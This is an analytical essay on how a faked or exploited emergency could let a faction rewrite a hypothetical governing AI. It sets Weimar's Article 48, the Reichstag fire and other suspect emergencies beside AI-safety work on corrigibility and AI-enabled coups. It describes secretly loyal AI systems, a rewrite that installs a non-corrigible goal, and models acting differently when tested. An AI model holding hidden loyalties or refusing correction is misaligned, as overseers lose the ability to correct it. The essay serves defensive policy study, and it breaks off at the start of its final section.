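# Manufactured emergencies and the emergency correction of a governing AI

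## What a false emergency could do to a governing AI

A governing AI is an AI system with standing authority over public decisions. It might decide which districts lose electricity in a shortage or where a region builds its hospitals, and its decisions take effect unless a human authority overturns them. No such system exists. Cities today use automation for narrower tasks. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) lists heating and ventilation in buildings, distribution grids and traffic signals. The "kill switches" in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) are for companies' own AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

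*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) comes closest to a published definition of a governing AI. It describes a "bounded superintelligent authority" for political theorists to examine, but doesn't propose how to implement one. This authority is an AI system far more capable than any human institution. A constitution confines it to a stated domain and leaves everything else to lower levels of government. It must be reauthorized regularly, and human institutions must have a way to constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it. The abuse described below could involve any AI system whose decisions are binding, even one without superhuman ability.

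Here, correction means any change that humans order to a governing AI, from a pause to a rewrite of its goals or its removal. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it stays open to such changes; *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses the phrase "amenable to correction, shutdown, or modification". A constitution for a governing AI would probably offer two procedures. The ordinary procedure is slow because it requires deliberation, notice and review before a change takes effect. The emergency procedure skips or postpones some of those checks once someone declares an emergency. The declarer is the person or body that decides an emergency exists, and the corrector is the one that then orders the change. The law may give both jobs to the same office. The trigger is the set of facts that the declarer must establish before declaring an emergency.

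Requiring a legal process before switching off an AI system is not obviously more dangerous than allowing immediate shutdown. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), which defends due process for some future AI systems, points out that filing legal papers to switch off a cooperative system may be easier than switching off a rogue one that resists, even if the rogue one requires no papers. But legal papers take time, and a real failure may not leave any. An emergency procedure is meant for such cases, and someone might fake an emergency to skip the legal process.

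### How the abuse would run

Suppose a country gives a governing AI authority over its electricity. The system rations power in shortages, awards the contracts for new power stations, and publishes its reasons for each award. The energy minister and two generating companies want those companies to get the contracts. To change the system under the ordinary procedure, they would have to publish the proposed change, wait ninety days for objections and win a vote in the legislature, and they would lose the vote. But the minister can declare an emergency, which allows the grid office to rewrite the system the same evening, with a review six months later.

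Then the capital loses power. The minister declares an emergency and blames the governing AI. The grid office skips the notice, the objections and the vote, as the law allows. Its engineers install a new version that scores bids differently. They also make a smaller but more important change, which stops the system from publishing its reasons and from reporting contacts between ministers and bidders to the state auditor. When the review panel finally asks for the records of the blackout, it gets them from the system that the grid office rewrote that evening.

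The faction used one of the system's safeguards without having to break any. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible when it gives an AI agent no incentive to avoid updates that arrive through designated channels. This definition covers the channel but not the motives of the people who control it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. It calls the design of agents that are reliably corrigible but not submissive an unsolved problem. A false emergency makes the problem harder because the declaration makes the grid office a legitimate principal for the evening.

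For the same reason, the phrase "human control" is too broad here. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that a government's control can grow at the expense of the people's. In the example, different humans control the governing AI before and after the blackout.

### Five ways a crisis can serve a faction

The emergency could have come about in several ways. In a fabricated crisis, there is no blackout, but the minister's office circulates forged meter readings and announces that the grid is hours from collapse. In a provoked crisis, the power does go out, because an engineer paid by one of the companies opened the breakers. In a knowingly allowed crisis, the company reads a maintenance report in May, learns that a main transformer will fail in the first heatwave, and withholds the report until July. In an exaggerated crisis, one suburb loses power for two hours and the minister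 describes a national breakdown.

All four of these emergencies are manufactured, but in the fifth case the minister exploits a real one. A storm that nobody foresaw brings down the lines, the damage is as bad as he says, and he attaches the new bidding rule to the repair order. An investigator who tried to prove the emergency false would find that it was real, and the companies would still get their contracts. To expose the minister, the investigator would have to compare the correction with the crisis and ask what bidding rules have to do with fallen lines.

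The boundaries between these kinds of crisis blur in practice. There is no sharp line between knowing about a risk and suspecting it, and a small provocation may set off a large crisis that the people behind it did not intend. Outsiders may argue for decades about which kind of crisis occurred, as they have over the Reichstag fire of 1933.

### A crisis in the world and a failure of the system

A crisis such as a blackout can happen without the governing AI failing, and the AI can fail without a crisis, for example by cutting power to hospitals because of a faulty rule. A blackout alone is therefore no reason to rewrite the software that is rationing the remaining power, which may be doing it well. The faction often just conflates the two, arguing that the AI has failed because there is a blackout and the AI is in charge of electricity.

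Hudson lists three reasons for changing an AI agent's goal. The designers may have specified the goal wrongly; the system may have learned a well-specified goal badly, or applied it badly in unfamiliar conditions; or people may now want something else. The first two are failures, and either could be urgent. The third is a political decision, and there seems to be no reason it could not go through the ordinary procedure. The minister's new bidding rule is an example of the third, although it was presented as a repair.

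A faction can also manufacture the failure itself. If its engineers feed a governing AI false readings that show the hospitals running on their own generators, the AI will send the hospitals' power elsewhere even though it is working correctly, and anyone watching its output will think it has malfunctioned.

Crises can also expand a governing AI's power. Rost warns that a pandemic, a financial collapse or a military threat would create pressure for a superhuman authority to act beyond its mandate, and that it would likely gain approval afterwards if it succeeded. So a manufactured emergency might help people who want the governing AI to have more power, as well as people who want to seize the power it has.

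### Why control of the system might be worth a coup

Faking a national emergency is risky, so a faction would need a large prize to attempt it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why controlling advanced AI could be such a prize. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The report starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

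AI that could do the work of all these people would remove that dependence, and the report names three ways a small group might benefit. An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. It could be secretly loyal, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that surpass human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. These factors reinforce one another. A chief executive whose staff consists of obedient AI systems could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after, until a later generation runs an army. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy used computation as efficiently as a human brain.

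The plotters would not need to control the whole military. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because, as Davidson explains, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, soldiers want to be on the winning side. The plotters' main task is therefore to convince them that the outcome is already settled. He thinks secret control of a tenth of an automated force could be enough if the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

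In one of the illustrative scenarios in Forethought's report, a head of state with exclusive access to advanced AI uses it to mount a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, lets a foreign power take the blame, and invokes emergency powers of the general kind that many constitutions contain. Forethought does not discuss a governing AI that humans can correct under an emergency procedure, so applying the argument to that case is an inference. The danger seems greater there. Forethought's plotters must first get loyal systems into the army and the ministries, past any courts, legislators and journalists who stand in the way, whereas a governing AI is already in place and a single correction could change whom it serves.

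The report is limited as evidence because its scenarios are invented, it puts no probability on a coup, and it says the capabilities it discusses were far beyond the systems of April 2025. The incentive to fake an emergency also depends on how much authority the governing AI has. Authority over electricity contracts would be enough to motivate fraud and perhaps some sabotage, but authority over police, courts and elections would be a much stronger incentive.

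### Why one correction may be enough

When a government abuses emergency powers over human institutions, people who can undo the damage usually remain in their posts. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites the South Korean constitutional crisis of 2024, in which several military commanders refused orders and probably prevented something worse. Rewriting a governing AI leaves no equivalent in place, because every copy changes at once and none keeps its earlier allegiance.

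The correction may also prevent others from reversing it. Hudson's definition of a corrigible goal constrains the agent but not the content of the update, so the people who control the channel could use it to install a goal that is not corrigible or to change the list of people who may send updates. A system that accepts every authorised correction will accept either change, and may then refuse later attempts to undo it.

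Rost notes that a central bank can be opaque and still answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders, because those checks work independently. With an AI system far more capable than its overseers, the checks would fail together, since each depends on the overseers' ability to judge what the system does. By extension, something similar could happen with a much less capable governing AI if the auditor, the courts and the legislature all take their evidence from records that the AI produces.

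The change could still be reversed, and this would be much easier if someone outside the faction had an intact copy of the earlier version. Forethought's coup report recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and storing it in several safe places, so that anyone can later check for tampering. This would reveal a secret change, but it would help less against the minister, because the grid office changed the system openly and his lawful declaration allowed it to.

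### False alarms and missed emergencies

An emergency procedure can fail by correcting the AI when there is no real emergency (a false alarm) or by not acting when there is one (a missed emergency). A manufactured emergency is a false alarm that somebody arranges. If somebody provokes a blackout or knowingly allows one, people still lose power, but the case for rewriting the system is false.

Even an honest false alarm can do serious harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that where AI is part of power grids, communications and the financial system, it may be impossible to shut down without disrupting civilisation.

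Reducing the risk of a false alarm tends to raise the risk of missing a real emergency, and vice versa. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the question of who should be able to shut down a system with several overseers, and mentions two extremes, letting any one of them do it alone or requiring all of them to act together. Suppose there are five overseers, each with a one-in-ten chance of judging wrongly, independently of the rest. If any one of them can order a shutdown, the chance of a false alarm when all is well is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, while the chance of missing a real emergency is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five must agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to one in 100,000, but the chance of missing a real emergency rises to about 41 per cent.

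A majority rule does much better, with both error rates just under 1 per cent. But this assumes that the five overseers err independently, which a staged emergency can prevent. If all five rely on the same forged readings, they will make the same mistake, and a majority vote will be no more reliable than one overseer's judgment. A faction can also choose when to stage the emergency, so a record of accidental false alarms will understate the danger.

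Blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers run under rules meant to be unchangeable, offer some real data on the trade-off. Many of them nonetheless let somebody freeze accounts or halt the network after a theft. These emergency powers can contain losses, but attackers and insiders can also abuse them. Elem and Talmon (2026) studied such powers in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* and found that the sizes of losses across 705 incidents followed a heavy-tailed distribution with an exponent of about 1.33. In the tail, a loss ten times as large is only about twenty-one times as rare, so a few catastrophes account for much of the harm. That is a reason to fear missed emergencies more than their frequency suggests. If a single false alarm can give someone permanent control of a governing AI, the same reasoning applies to false alarms. Either error could then be catastrophic,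 so "err on the side of caution" is no longer useful advice.

There are four main positions on what to do. One is to keep a fast emergency power to correct the governing AI, because a real failure could do irreparable harm before the ordinary procedure ends. Another is to have no emergency power, so that nobody gains a shortcut by staging a crisis. A third is to have a stop-only power, which would let humans pause or restrict the system or restore an earlier version, but not give it new goals. The fourth is to have a separate body declare the emergency, so that those who want to change the system do not also decide whether there is an emergency.

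## The Reichstag fire, Article 48 and other suspect emergencies

Arguments about emergency powers often begin with Germany's Weimar Republic (1919–1933). Article 48 of its constitution let the president act quickly in a crisis. On 27 February 1933 a fire gutted the Reichstag building, home of the elected lower house of parliament, and the next day Hitler's government used Article 48 to suspend civil liberties across the country. Historians still disagree about who lit the fire. The people who wrote, used and studied Article 48 had human governments in mind, so applying their experience to a governing AI is an inference, and in some respects a weak one.

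### What Article 48 allowed

The constitution's framers wanted an executive that could act when parliament was too slow. They gave the emergency power to the Reich president, whom voters elected directly to a seven-year term, and set it out in five paragraphs.

The first paragraph of Article 48 let the president use the army against a federal state that failed to fulfil its duties under the constitution or national law, to make it comply.

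Article 48's second paragraph caused most of the later trouble. It let the president take the measures necessary to restore public order and security, again with the army if need be, when they were "seriously disturbed or endangered" (as translated in Consider the Source New York's *Document 3*). He could also temporarily suspend seven rights, wholly or in part: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of letters and telephone calls, freedom of expression, freedom of assembly, freedom of association, and property. Lawyers disagreed about whether he could override anything outside that list.

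The third paragraph required the president to inform the Reichstag of such measures without delay and to revoke them if a majority demanded it. The fourth let a state government take similar temporary measures on its own territory when waiting would be dangerous, though the president or the Reichstag could cancel them. The fifth left the details to a later law. The Reichstag never passed one, so no statute defined what counted as a disturbance or how long a suspension could last.

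Under Article 48, the president both declared the emergency and ordered the measures, and he interpreted for himself the phrase that triggered these powers. Each decree needed the signature of the chancellor or a minister, but the president appointed the chancellor and could dismiss him. The Reichstag could revoke a decree, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag, and up to sixty days could then pass before an election. The constitution allowed only one dissolution for the same reason, which did little to restrain the president because he could give a different reason.

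According to an article in JUSTICE, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, a major defect was that no legal body could assess whether the president was acting within the constitution, partly because Carl Schmitt and other prominent theorists held that the president was the constitution's guardian. This is slightly overstated, because a court did rule on one use of Article 48 in 1932, although the ruling changed little.

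### From Ebert to rule by decree

Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the republic's first president, invoked Article 48 on 136 occasions. Many of the crises were real. In October 1923 Communists joined the governments of Saxony and Thuringia while secretly preparing a revolution, and Ebert sent in troops to remove them. When Hitler attempted a coup in Munich that November, Ebert handed executive power to the head of the army, who gave it back the following February. Ebert generally acted in agreement with the government and parliament.

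He also stretched Article 48 by letting his chancellor Wilhelm Cuno use it against inflation, although the text referred to public order and it was doubtful whether that covered the currency. Parliament grew used to such shortcuts too. According to the historian Stibbe, the centrist parties came out of the First World War believing that a temporary dictatorship, on terms set responsibly by parliament, could protect democracy and was better than giving full powers to the generals. They passed two enabling acts in late 1923 on that basis. Respectable politicians had therefore been using emergency rule for a decade before someone wanted to abuse it.

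The decisive change came in July 1930, under Ebert's successor, Paul von Hindenburg. The Reichstag voted down a bill of tax rises and spending cuts proposed by his chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, and Hindenburg then enacted it under Article 48. On 18 July the Reichstag used its right to revoke the decree, by 236 votes to 221. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day, and the government reissued its programme by decree while there was no parliament to revoke it.

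The Reichstag's check on emergency decrees had worked as written, but the president had responded by dissolving the Reichstag. In the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. Another revocation might bring another dissolution and even more Nazi deputies, so the Social Democrats tolerated Brüning's decrees. In 1930 the Reichstag passed 98 laws and Hindenburg issued 5 emergency decrees that served as laws. In 1932 the Reichstag passed 5 laws and he issued 60 such decrees.

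The Reichstag tried once more in September 1932, when it voted against the chancellor, Franz von Papen, by more than ten to one. Papen had brought a dissolution order into the chamber, and the government treated the vote as void.

None of this required a manufactured emergency, since the Depression was real and severe. But part of Brüning's emergency was that he lacked a majority in parliament, and that kind of emergency ends only when parliament agrees with the government.

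### The takeover of Prussia

Prussia held about three-fifths of Germany's population and its largest police force. In 1932 Papen wanted to remove the Prussian government, a coalition led by the Social Democrat Otto Braun. The coalition had lost its majority in April but stayed in office because the new state parliament could not agree on a successor.

In June Papen's government lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazi stormtroopers, and street violence rose. On 17 July an SA march through a Communist district of Altona, then a Prussian town beside Hamburg, ended in gunfire that killed eighteen people. Three days later Papen announced that Prussia could no longer keep order. He used an Article 48 decree to remove its ministers and make himself Reich commissioner for the state, while the army took charge in Berlin. Papen used the deaths in Altona to justify the decree, but Hindenburg had signed it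 on 14 July, three days before the march, and left the date blank.

Papen at least exploited a real crisis. It is harder to establish whether he lifted the ban to produce violence, because he also lifted it in return for Hitler's temporary toleration of his government.

Prussia sued, and on 25 October the State Court in Leipzig rejected the claim that Prussia had failed in its duties but held that the president could install commissioners temporarily to restore order. Braun's ministers regained some formal rights but no real power, and the commissioners kept control of the police. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his colleague Hermann Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry as a commissioner, and with it the police force that Papen had seized for conservatives six months earlier.

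### From the fire to the Enabling Act

Hitler had no majority, so he asked for an election, and Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag on 1 February. Even before the fire, a decree of 4 February allowed the authorities to ban meetings and newspapers.

A Berlin fire station received the first alarm from the Reichstag shortly after 9 p.m. on 27 February, six days before the vote. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a young Dutch communist, inside the building. Göring told Hitler at the scene that the fire was a Communist outrage, and the government announced that a revolution had begun and started making arrests that night.

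On 28 February Hindenburg signed the Decree for the Protection of People and State, commonly called the Reichstag Fire Decree. It suspended all seven rights listed in Article 48 "until further notice". It also let the national government take over the powers of any state it judged to have failed to restore order, and it extended the death penalty. The police could now hold opponents without charge. There was no sitting Reichstag to revoke the decree, because Hindenburg had dissolved it four weeks earlier.

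Thousands of Communists and Social Democrats went to prison while the Nazi campaign continued undisturbed. Even so, the Nazis won only 43.9 per cent of the vote on 5 March, according to *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People* (German History in Documents and Images). With their nationalist allies they had a bare majority, but they needed two-thirds to let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution.

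The Reichstag passed the Enabling Act on 23 March by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats opposed. All 81 Communist deputies and 26 Social Democrats were in prison, in hiding or in exile. Göring, who presided over the chamber, lowered the quorum from 432 to 378 by leaving the Communists out of the count, and SA men stood inside the hall.

The act's 444 votes came to 68.6 per cent of all 647 seats, so it would have cleared two-thirds even if every absent deputy had come and voted no. The count therefore doesn't quite show that the arrests won the vote. The act did need the 72 votes of the Catholic Centre Party, whose leader, Ludwig Kaas, had negotiated promises about Catholic schools and civil servants. Some of his deputies were also afraid, and the Fire Decree mattered because it gave them good reason to be.

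The Enabling Act was formally a constitutional amendment with a four-year limit, and the Fire Decree was a temporary measure under Article 48, but both lasted as long as the regime. The Nazis used the Fire Decree to imprison people without trial until 1945.

### Who set the fire

Van der Lubbe insisted throughout that he had acted alone. The Nazis said he was part of a Communist plot. Communists in exile said the Nazis had used him, and published a bestselling book that argued this with partly invented evidence. A court in Leipzig tried him and four Communists from September to December 1933. It sentenced him to death and acquitted the other four for lack of evidence, although the presiding judge maintained that there had been a Communist conspiracy.

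For some years after the war, many people assumed that the Nazis had set the fire. Fritz Tobias, a West German civil servant and amateur historian, argued in a series of articles in *Der Spiegel* that ended in 1960 that van der Lubbe had needed no accomplices. Tobias showed that van der Lubbe had tried to burn several other buildings in Berlin in the days before. The historian Hans Mommsen supported him, and also concluded that the Nazi leaders were close to panic that night and seemed to take the fire as proof of the revolution they had been predicting. In 1998 Ian Kershaw, a biographer of Hitler, wrote that nearly all historians accepted that van der Lubbe had acted alone.

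Some historians still dispute Tobias's conclusion that one man set the fire alone. Experts at the original trial had testified that one man could not have started so large a fire so quickly with the materials he carried. The Swiss historian Walther Hofer organised a conference in 1973 to rebut Tobias, and pointed out that some of the detectives on the case had been Nazis. Mommsen replied, fairly, that this was not positive evidence of accomplices. In 2014 the historian Benjamin Carter Hett argued that Tobias had trusted the post-war testimony of former SS men who had investigated the fire and had reputations to protect, even where records from 1933 contradicted them. Hett thinks one person could not have set the fire and that the evidence points towards the Nazis more than the Communists. Richard J. Evans, a leading historian of Nazi Germany, reviewed the book unfavourably and regards the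 theory of a Nazi plot as a conspiracy theory.

In 2019 German newspapers published an affidavit that a former SA man, Hans-Martin Lennings, had sworn in 1955. Lennings stated that he and his unit had driven van der Lubbe to the Reichstag and had noticed smoke and a smell of burning when they arrived. A copy was among Tobias's papers. If Lennings told the truth, van der Lubbe cannot have started the fire. But his is a single account of a night twenty-two years earlier, and he did not claim to know who had lit the fire. The affidavit gives good reason to doubt how carefully Tobias handled his evidence, but weaker reason to blame the SA. Most specialists still favour the view that van der Lubbe acted alone.

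Understanding emergency powers does not require settling who lit the fire. Hindenburg signed the same decree whether the SA provoked the crisis by lighting the fire or van der Lubbe acted alone and the Nazis exaggerated his arson into a national uprising. Mommsen's picture of panic suggests that the Nazi leaders may even have half believed their own story, but a false alarm would have given them the same powers whether or not they were sincere.

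The most important claim to check was that a revolution had begun. An honest investigator could have reported within days that no uprising had followed the fire, without knowing who set it. The arson inquiry took nearly ten months. Its acquittals came long after the decree had achieved its purpose, and they did not lead anyone to withdraw it.

### The Cohen Plan in Brazil

Brazil offers a clearer case of fabrication. In 1937 President Getúlio Vargas was nearing the end of his term, and the constitution barred him from standing in the election due in January 1938. On 30 September his government announced that the army had discovered the so-called Cohen Plan, a Communist plan for strikes, arson and the murder of officials. Congress declared a state of war the next day. On 10 November Vargas closed Congress, imposed a new constitution and cancelled the election. His dictatorship, the Estado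 Novo, lasted until 1945.

Captain Olímpio Mourão Filho had written the supposedly Communist plan. He was an army officer who also ran intelligence for the Integralists, Brazil's fascist-inspired movement. General Góis Monteiro, the army's chief of staff in 1937, exposed the fraud in 1945. Mourão admitted writing the plan but said it was an exercise for the Integralists, imagining how a Communist rising might unfold, and that the army had passed it off as genuine without his consent.

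It is therefore established that he wrote the plan and that it was fake. Who decided to present it as real, and how much Vargas knew, are still disputed. Góis Monteiro's account of who deceived whom deserves some suspicion, since he was a senior member of the regime that benefited.

The forgery was believable because Communists had attempted an armed uprising in 1935. The legislature was in session and free to vote no, but it approved the emergency based on a document its members could not check overnight.

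### The Enrile ambush in the Philippines

On the evening of 22 September 1972, gunmen fired on the car of Juan Ponce Enrile, the Philippine defence secretary, in a suburb of Manila. Enrile was in a different car and was unhurt. President Ferdinand Marcos wrote in his diary that night that the attack made martial law necessary. Soldiers began arresting his opponents within hours, and he announced martial law on television the following evening. Marcos, too, was in the last term the constitution allowed him, but he ruled until 1986.

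In February 1986 Enrile turned against Marcos and said that the ambush had been staged. In his 2012 memoir he said instead that it had been real. Both statements suited him at the time, since in 1986 he was leading a revolt and wanted the public to trust him, and in 2012 he was defending his record. The staging is widely believed but was never proved in court.

The documents are better evidence than Enrile's word. The martial law proclamation is dated 21 September, the day before the shooting, and gives a Communist insurgency and a series of bombings as its grounds. Marcos had already decided to impose martial law, whatever happened to the car. Nine days before the ambush, Senator Benigno Aquino had told the Senate about a military plan to put the Manila area under army control. Marcos went ahead anyway, and Aquino was among the first people the soldiers arrested.

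### South Korea's martial law of 2024

South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, saying he had to protect the country from anti-state forces. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had been blocking his programme. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) describes how the declaration effectively banned all political activity and how Yoon sent troops to keep legislators out of the Assembly. The constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Enough members got past the soldiers and police to form a quorum, according to América TeVé's *Fiscal surcoreano pide la pena de muerte para el expresidente Yoon*, which carries an Associated Press report. All 190 members present voted to end martial law. It lasted about six hours in total.

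Prosecutors charged Yoon in November 2025 with ordering drone flights over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea. The trial court agreed in June 2026. Tastan Sevinc (2026), in *Ousted South Korean President Yoon jailed for 30 years over drone incursion*, quotes its finding that the defendants wanted to prompt "an armed provocation, such as a local conflict", or else a security crisis, to create the conditions for martial law. North Korea protested but did not attack, so on the courts' account Yoon declared martial law after failing to provoke the emergency that was meant to justify it.

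On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld the core of this finding but cut the sentence from 30 years to 23 because it treated abuse of power and aiding the enemy as a single offence, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon’s jail sentence in North Korea drone case*. The judges also read the law on aiding the enemy more narrowly than the trial court had, requiring actual harm to the country's military interests. They found such harm, but Shin and Lee report in *Court cuts Yoon’s sentence to 23 years in case over alleged plot* that the judges did not think the evidence showed a risk to South Korean lives and property. Yoon says the flights were a legitimate response to balloons of rubbish that North Korea had sent across the border. His lawyers plan to appeal to the Supreme Court, so the finding is not final.

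South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 because it saw no sign of an emergency that could justify his martial law decree, according to the summary in ABC Color's *Tribunal rebaja a 23 años la condena al expresidente surcoreano* (2026). A criminal court sentenced him to life imprisonment for insurrection in February 2026. He has appealed, arguing that declaring martial law is not in itself an insurrection and that he meant to warn the opposition. The decision is due on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

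The legislators who ended martial law did not know what the courts would later find about the drones. They only had to look around and decide that the country was not in the condition Yoon described. This took them a few hours, while the courts took two years to investigate the pretext. But the vote was possible only because the soldiers at the doors hesitated.

### How far the analogy holds

The motive is similar in all four of these notorious cases. Hitler lacked a majority, Vargas and Marcos were running out of lawful time in office, and Yoon faced an Assembly he could not control. Each wanted something he could not have got through the ordinary procedure, like the energy minister who would have lost the vote on the new bidding rule. The cases cannot show how often leaders abuse emergency powers, because people remember them for what the leaders did, and hardly anyone remembers most of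 Ebert's 136 uses of Article 48. Cross-country statistics are a better guide to that.

Someone who wants a fast emergency power to correct a governing AI could cite 1933 almost as easily as someone who wants none. Article 48 enlarged a ruler's power over citizens, whereas emergency correction is a power over the ruler and enlarges the power of whoever orders it. If the governing AI takes the place of Hitler's cabinet, the humans who can correct it resemble the Reichstag revoking a decree, or Hindenburg, who could have dismissed Hitler at any time and chose not to. On that reading, Weimar fell partly because nobody who was willing to correct the government quickly had the power to do it.

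The takeover of Prussia is the closer parallel to the capture of a governing AI. Papen used an emergency power against another government and took over its offices, files and police intact. Citizens kept obeying the same policemen. Six months later, the Nazis inherited the commissioners' powers from Papen's faction. A faction that captured a governing AI would likewise take control of the system first and then use it to gain power over citizens, and it might later lose the system to somebody worse.

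Having no emergency power would also have different consequences in the two cases. A German government without Article 48 would still have had police, courts and ordinary laws to deal with a riot. If a governing AI is itself failing and humans have no emergency procedure, the failing system stays in charge of the response. So even someone convinced that Weimar should have had no Article 48 need not conclude that a governing AI should be free from emergency correction.

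A false emergency is more dangerous when it is used to rewrite a governing AI, because the change may be harder to reverse. A legislature can repeal a decree, as the Reichstag did in July 1930 and the Korean Assembly did in a night, but a rewritten AI may refuse to be changed back. Decrees can also be hard to repeal in practice. The Fire Decree was repealable on paper for twelve years, and it survived because it had helped to imprison the people who would have voted against it. But the Nazis had to find and arrest those people one at a time, in public, with thousands of policemen who might have refused. The grid office in the earlier example would need only a few engineers to rewrite the AI in an evening.

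## The case for a fast emergency power

Suppose a faulty rule leads a governing AI to cut power to a city's hospitals, whose generators have fuel for a few days. The ordinary procedure in the earlier example takes more than ninety days, and patients would die long before it ended. Supporters of a fast emergency power start from failures like this one. They predict that hardly anyone in charge of a grid will let patients die to observe a notice period. If the law offers no fast procedure, they argue, somebody will correct the system unlawfully, with no rules on who may do it or how far they may go.

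### The argument from necessity

Niccolò Machiavelli made this argument about republics in his *Discourses on Livy* (c. 1517). In book 1, chapter 34, he observes that a republic's ordinary institutions are slow because no council or official can do everything alone and agreement takes time. A republic without a quick procedure must either keep its laws and be ruined, or break them to save itself. He thought that breaking them did harm even when it worked, since people who get used to seeing the law broken for good ends will later accept the same excuse for bad ones. He praised the Roman dictatorship for this reason, and also Venice, where a few citizens could settle urgent matters among themselves if they all agreed.

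Machiavelli also denied that a lawful emergency office creates tyrants. In his view, men who already have the power to take over a state will find themselves a title. This argument is less convincing for a governing AI. The energy minister in the earlier example had no soldiers, only a declaration that made the rewrite lawful, and without the emergency procedure he might have had no way to carry it out.

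Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 23 (1787) that nobody can predict the dangers a nation will face, so "no constitutional shackles can wisely be imposed" on the power responsible for its defence. He was defending a federal government that could raise armies and fleets, with Congress controlling much of that power, and was not proposing that anyone suspend the ordinary rules. But his premise also applies to a governing AI. Legislators could not list in advance every way it might fail, so a narrow trigger for the emergency power would miss some real emergencies, though a broad one would be easier for a faction to satisfy.

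In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter examined how Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States had governed in crises. He concluded that democracies sometimes have to concentrate power to survive, and he set eleven conditions for doing so.

Three of them concern the start. Emergency rule must be indispensable to preserving the state and its constitution, the people who will hold the power must not be the ones who decide to create it, and nobody should create it without providing for its end. While it lasts, those in power must act within the law, depart from normal rights and procedures no more than the crisis demands, and adopt nothing permanent. They should represent everyone who wants to defend the constitution, and they must answer for what they do. Someone else must decide when emergency rule ends. It must not outlast the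 crisis, and the country should then return as closely as possible to its earlier condition.

Article 48 failed the test at the start, because the president both declared the emergency and used the powers. The minister's rewrite of the governing AI would also fail it, and would break the rule against permanent measures. Rossiter had human governments in mind, but if his conditions apply to a governing AI, they justify a much narrower power than the one the minister used.

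How far necessity justifies even a narrow power depends on how much harm its abuse would do. In an invented example, a serious failure happens once in ten years and does one unit of harm a day, and the emergency procedure ends it after one day instead of ninety. The procedure then prevents 89 units of harm a decade, or 8.9 a year. If a faction's capture of the system would do 10,000 units of harm, the procedure is worth having only if it raises the yearly chance of capture by less than 8.9/10,000, a small margin of about 0.09 percentage points. Machiavelli would reply that capture is possible even without the procedure, because plotters can also exploit an improvised correction. If improvised corrections are just as common and just as easy to abuse, the lawful procedure adds no risk.

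### Preparing before a failure

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) make a related case about AI systems that escape human control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They define loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They warn that containment may not work if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. They want developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and to run regular exercises so that staff know when to escalate an incident.

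The RAND report's point about resources seems stronger for governing AIs, though the report is not about them. A governing AI with authority over electricity could do harm without first acquiring control of the grid, because the law would already have given it that control.

Somani and colleagues also give reasons not to act too fast. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent validation, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Someone who declares emergencies quickly on such evidence will raise some false alarms by mistake, and a staged emergency would be harder to notice among them.

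A legal power is also useless without the means to carry it out. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue that governments must build those means before they need them. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. One of their scenarios, the "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that world leaders take no substantial steps until AI has done serious harm. They rated the readiness of 35 technical measures. Eight of these, including controls built into AI chips that would let authorities monitor or restrict the chips' use, had no working prototypes.

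Barnett and colleagues discuss a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, which is a much larger task than correcting one governing AI. They acknowledge that the measures would greatly expand government authority, but argue that waiting until dangerous systems are in use would require far more invasive measures, if any still worked. Their argument suggests settling the emergency procedure for a governing AI before it takes office, when nobody yet knows which faction the procedure would favour.

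### The order that withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government quickly stopped two of Anthropic's AI models without a law made for the purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Fable 5's safeguards were classifiers, programs that screened requests and sent those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

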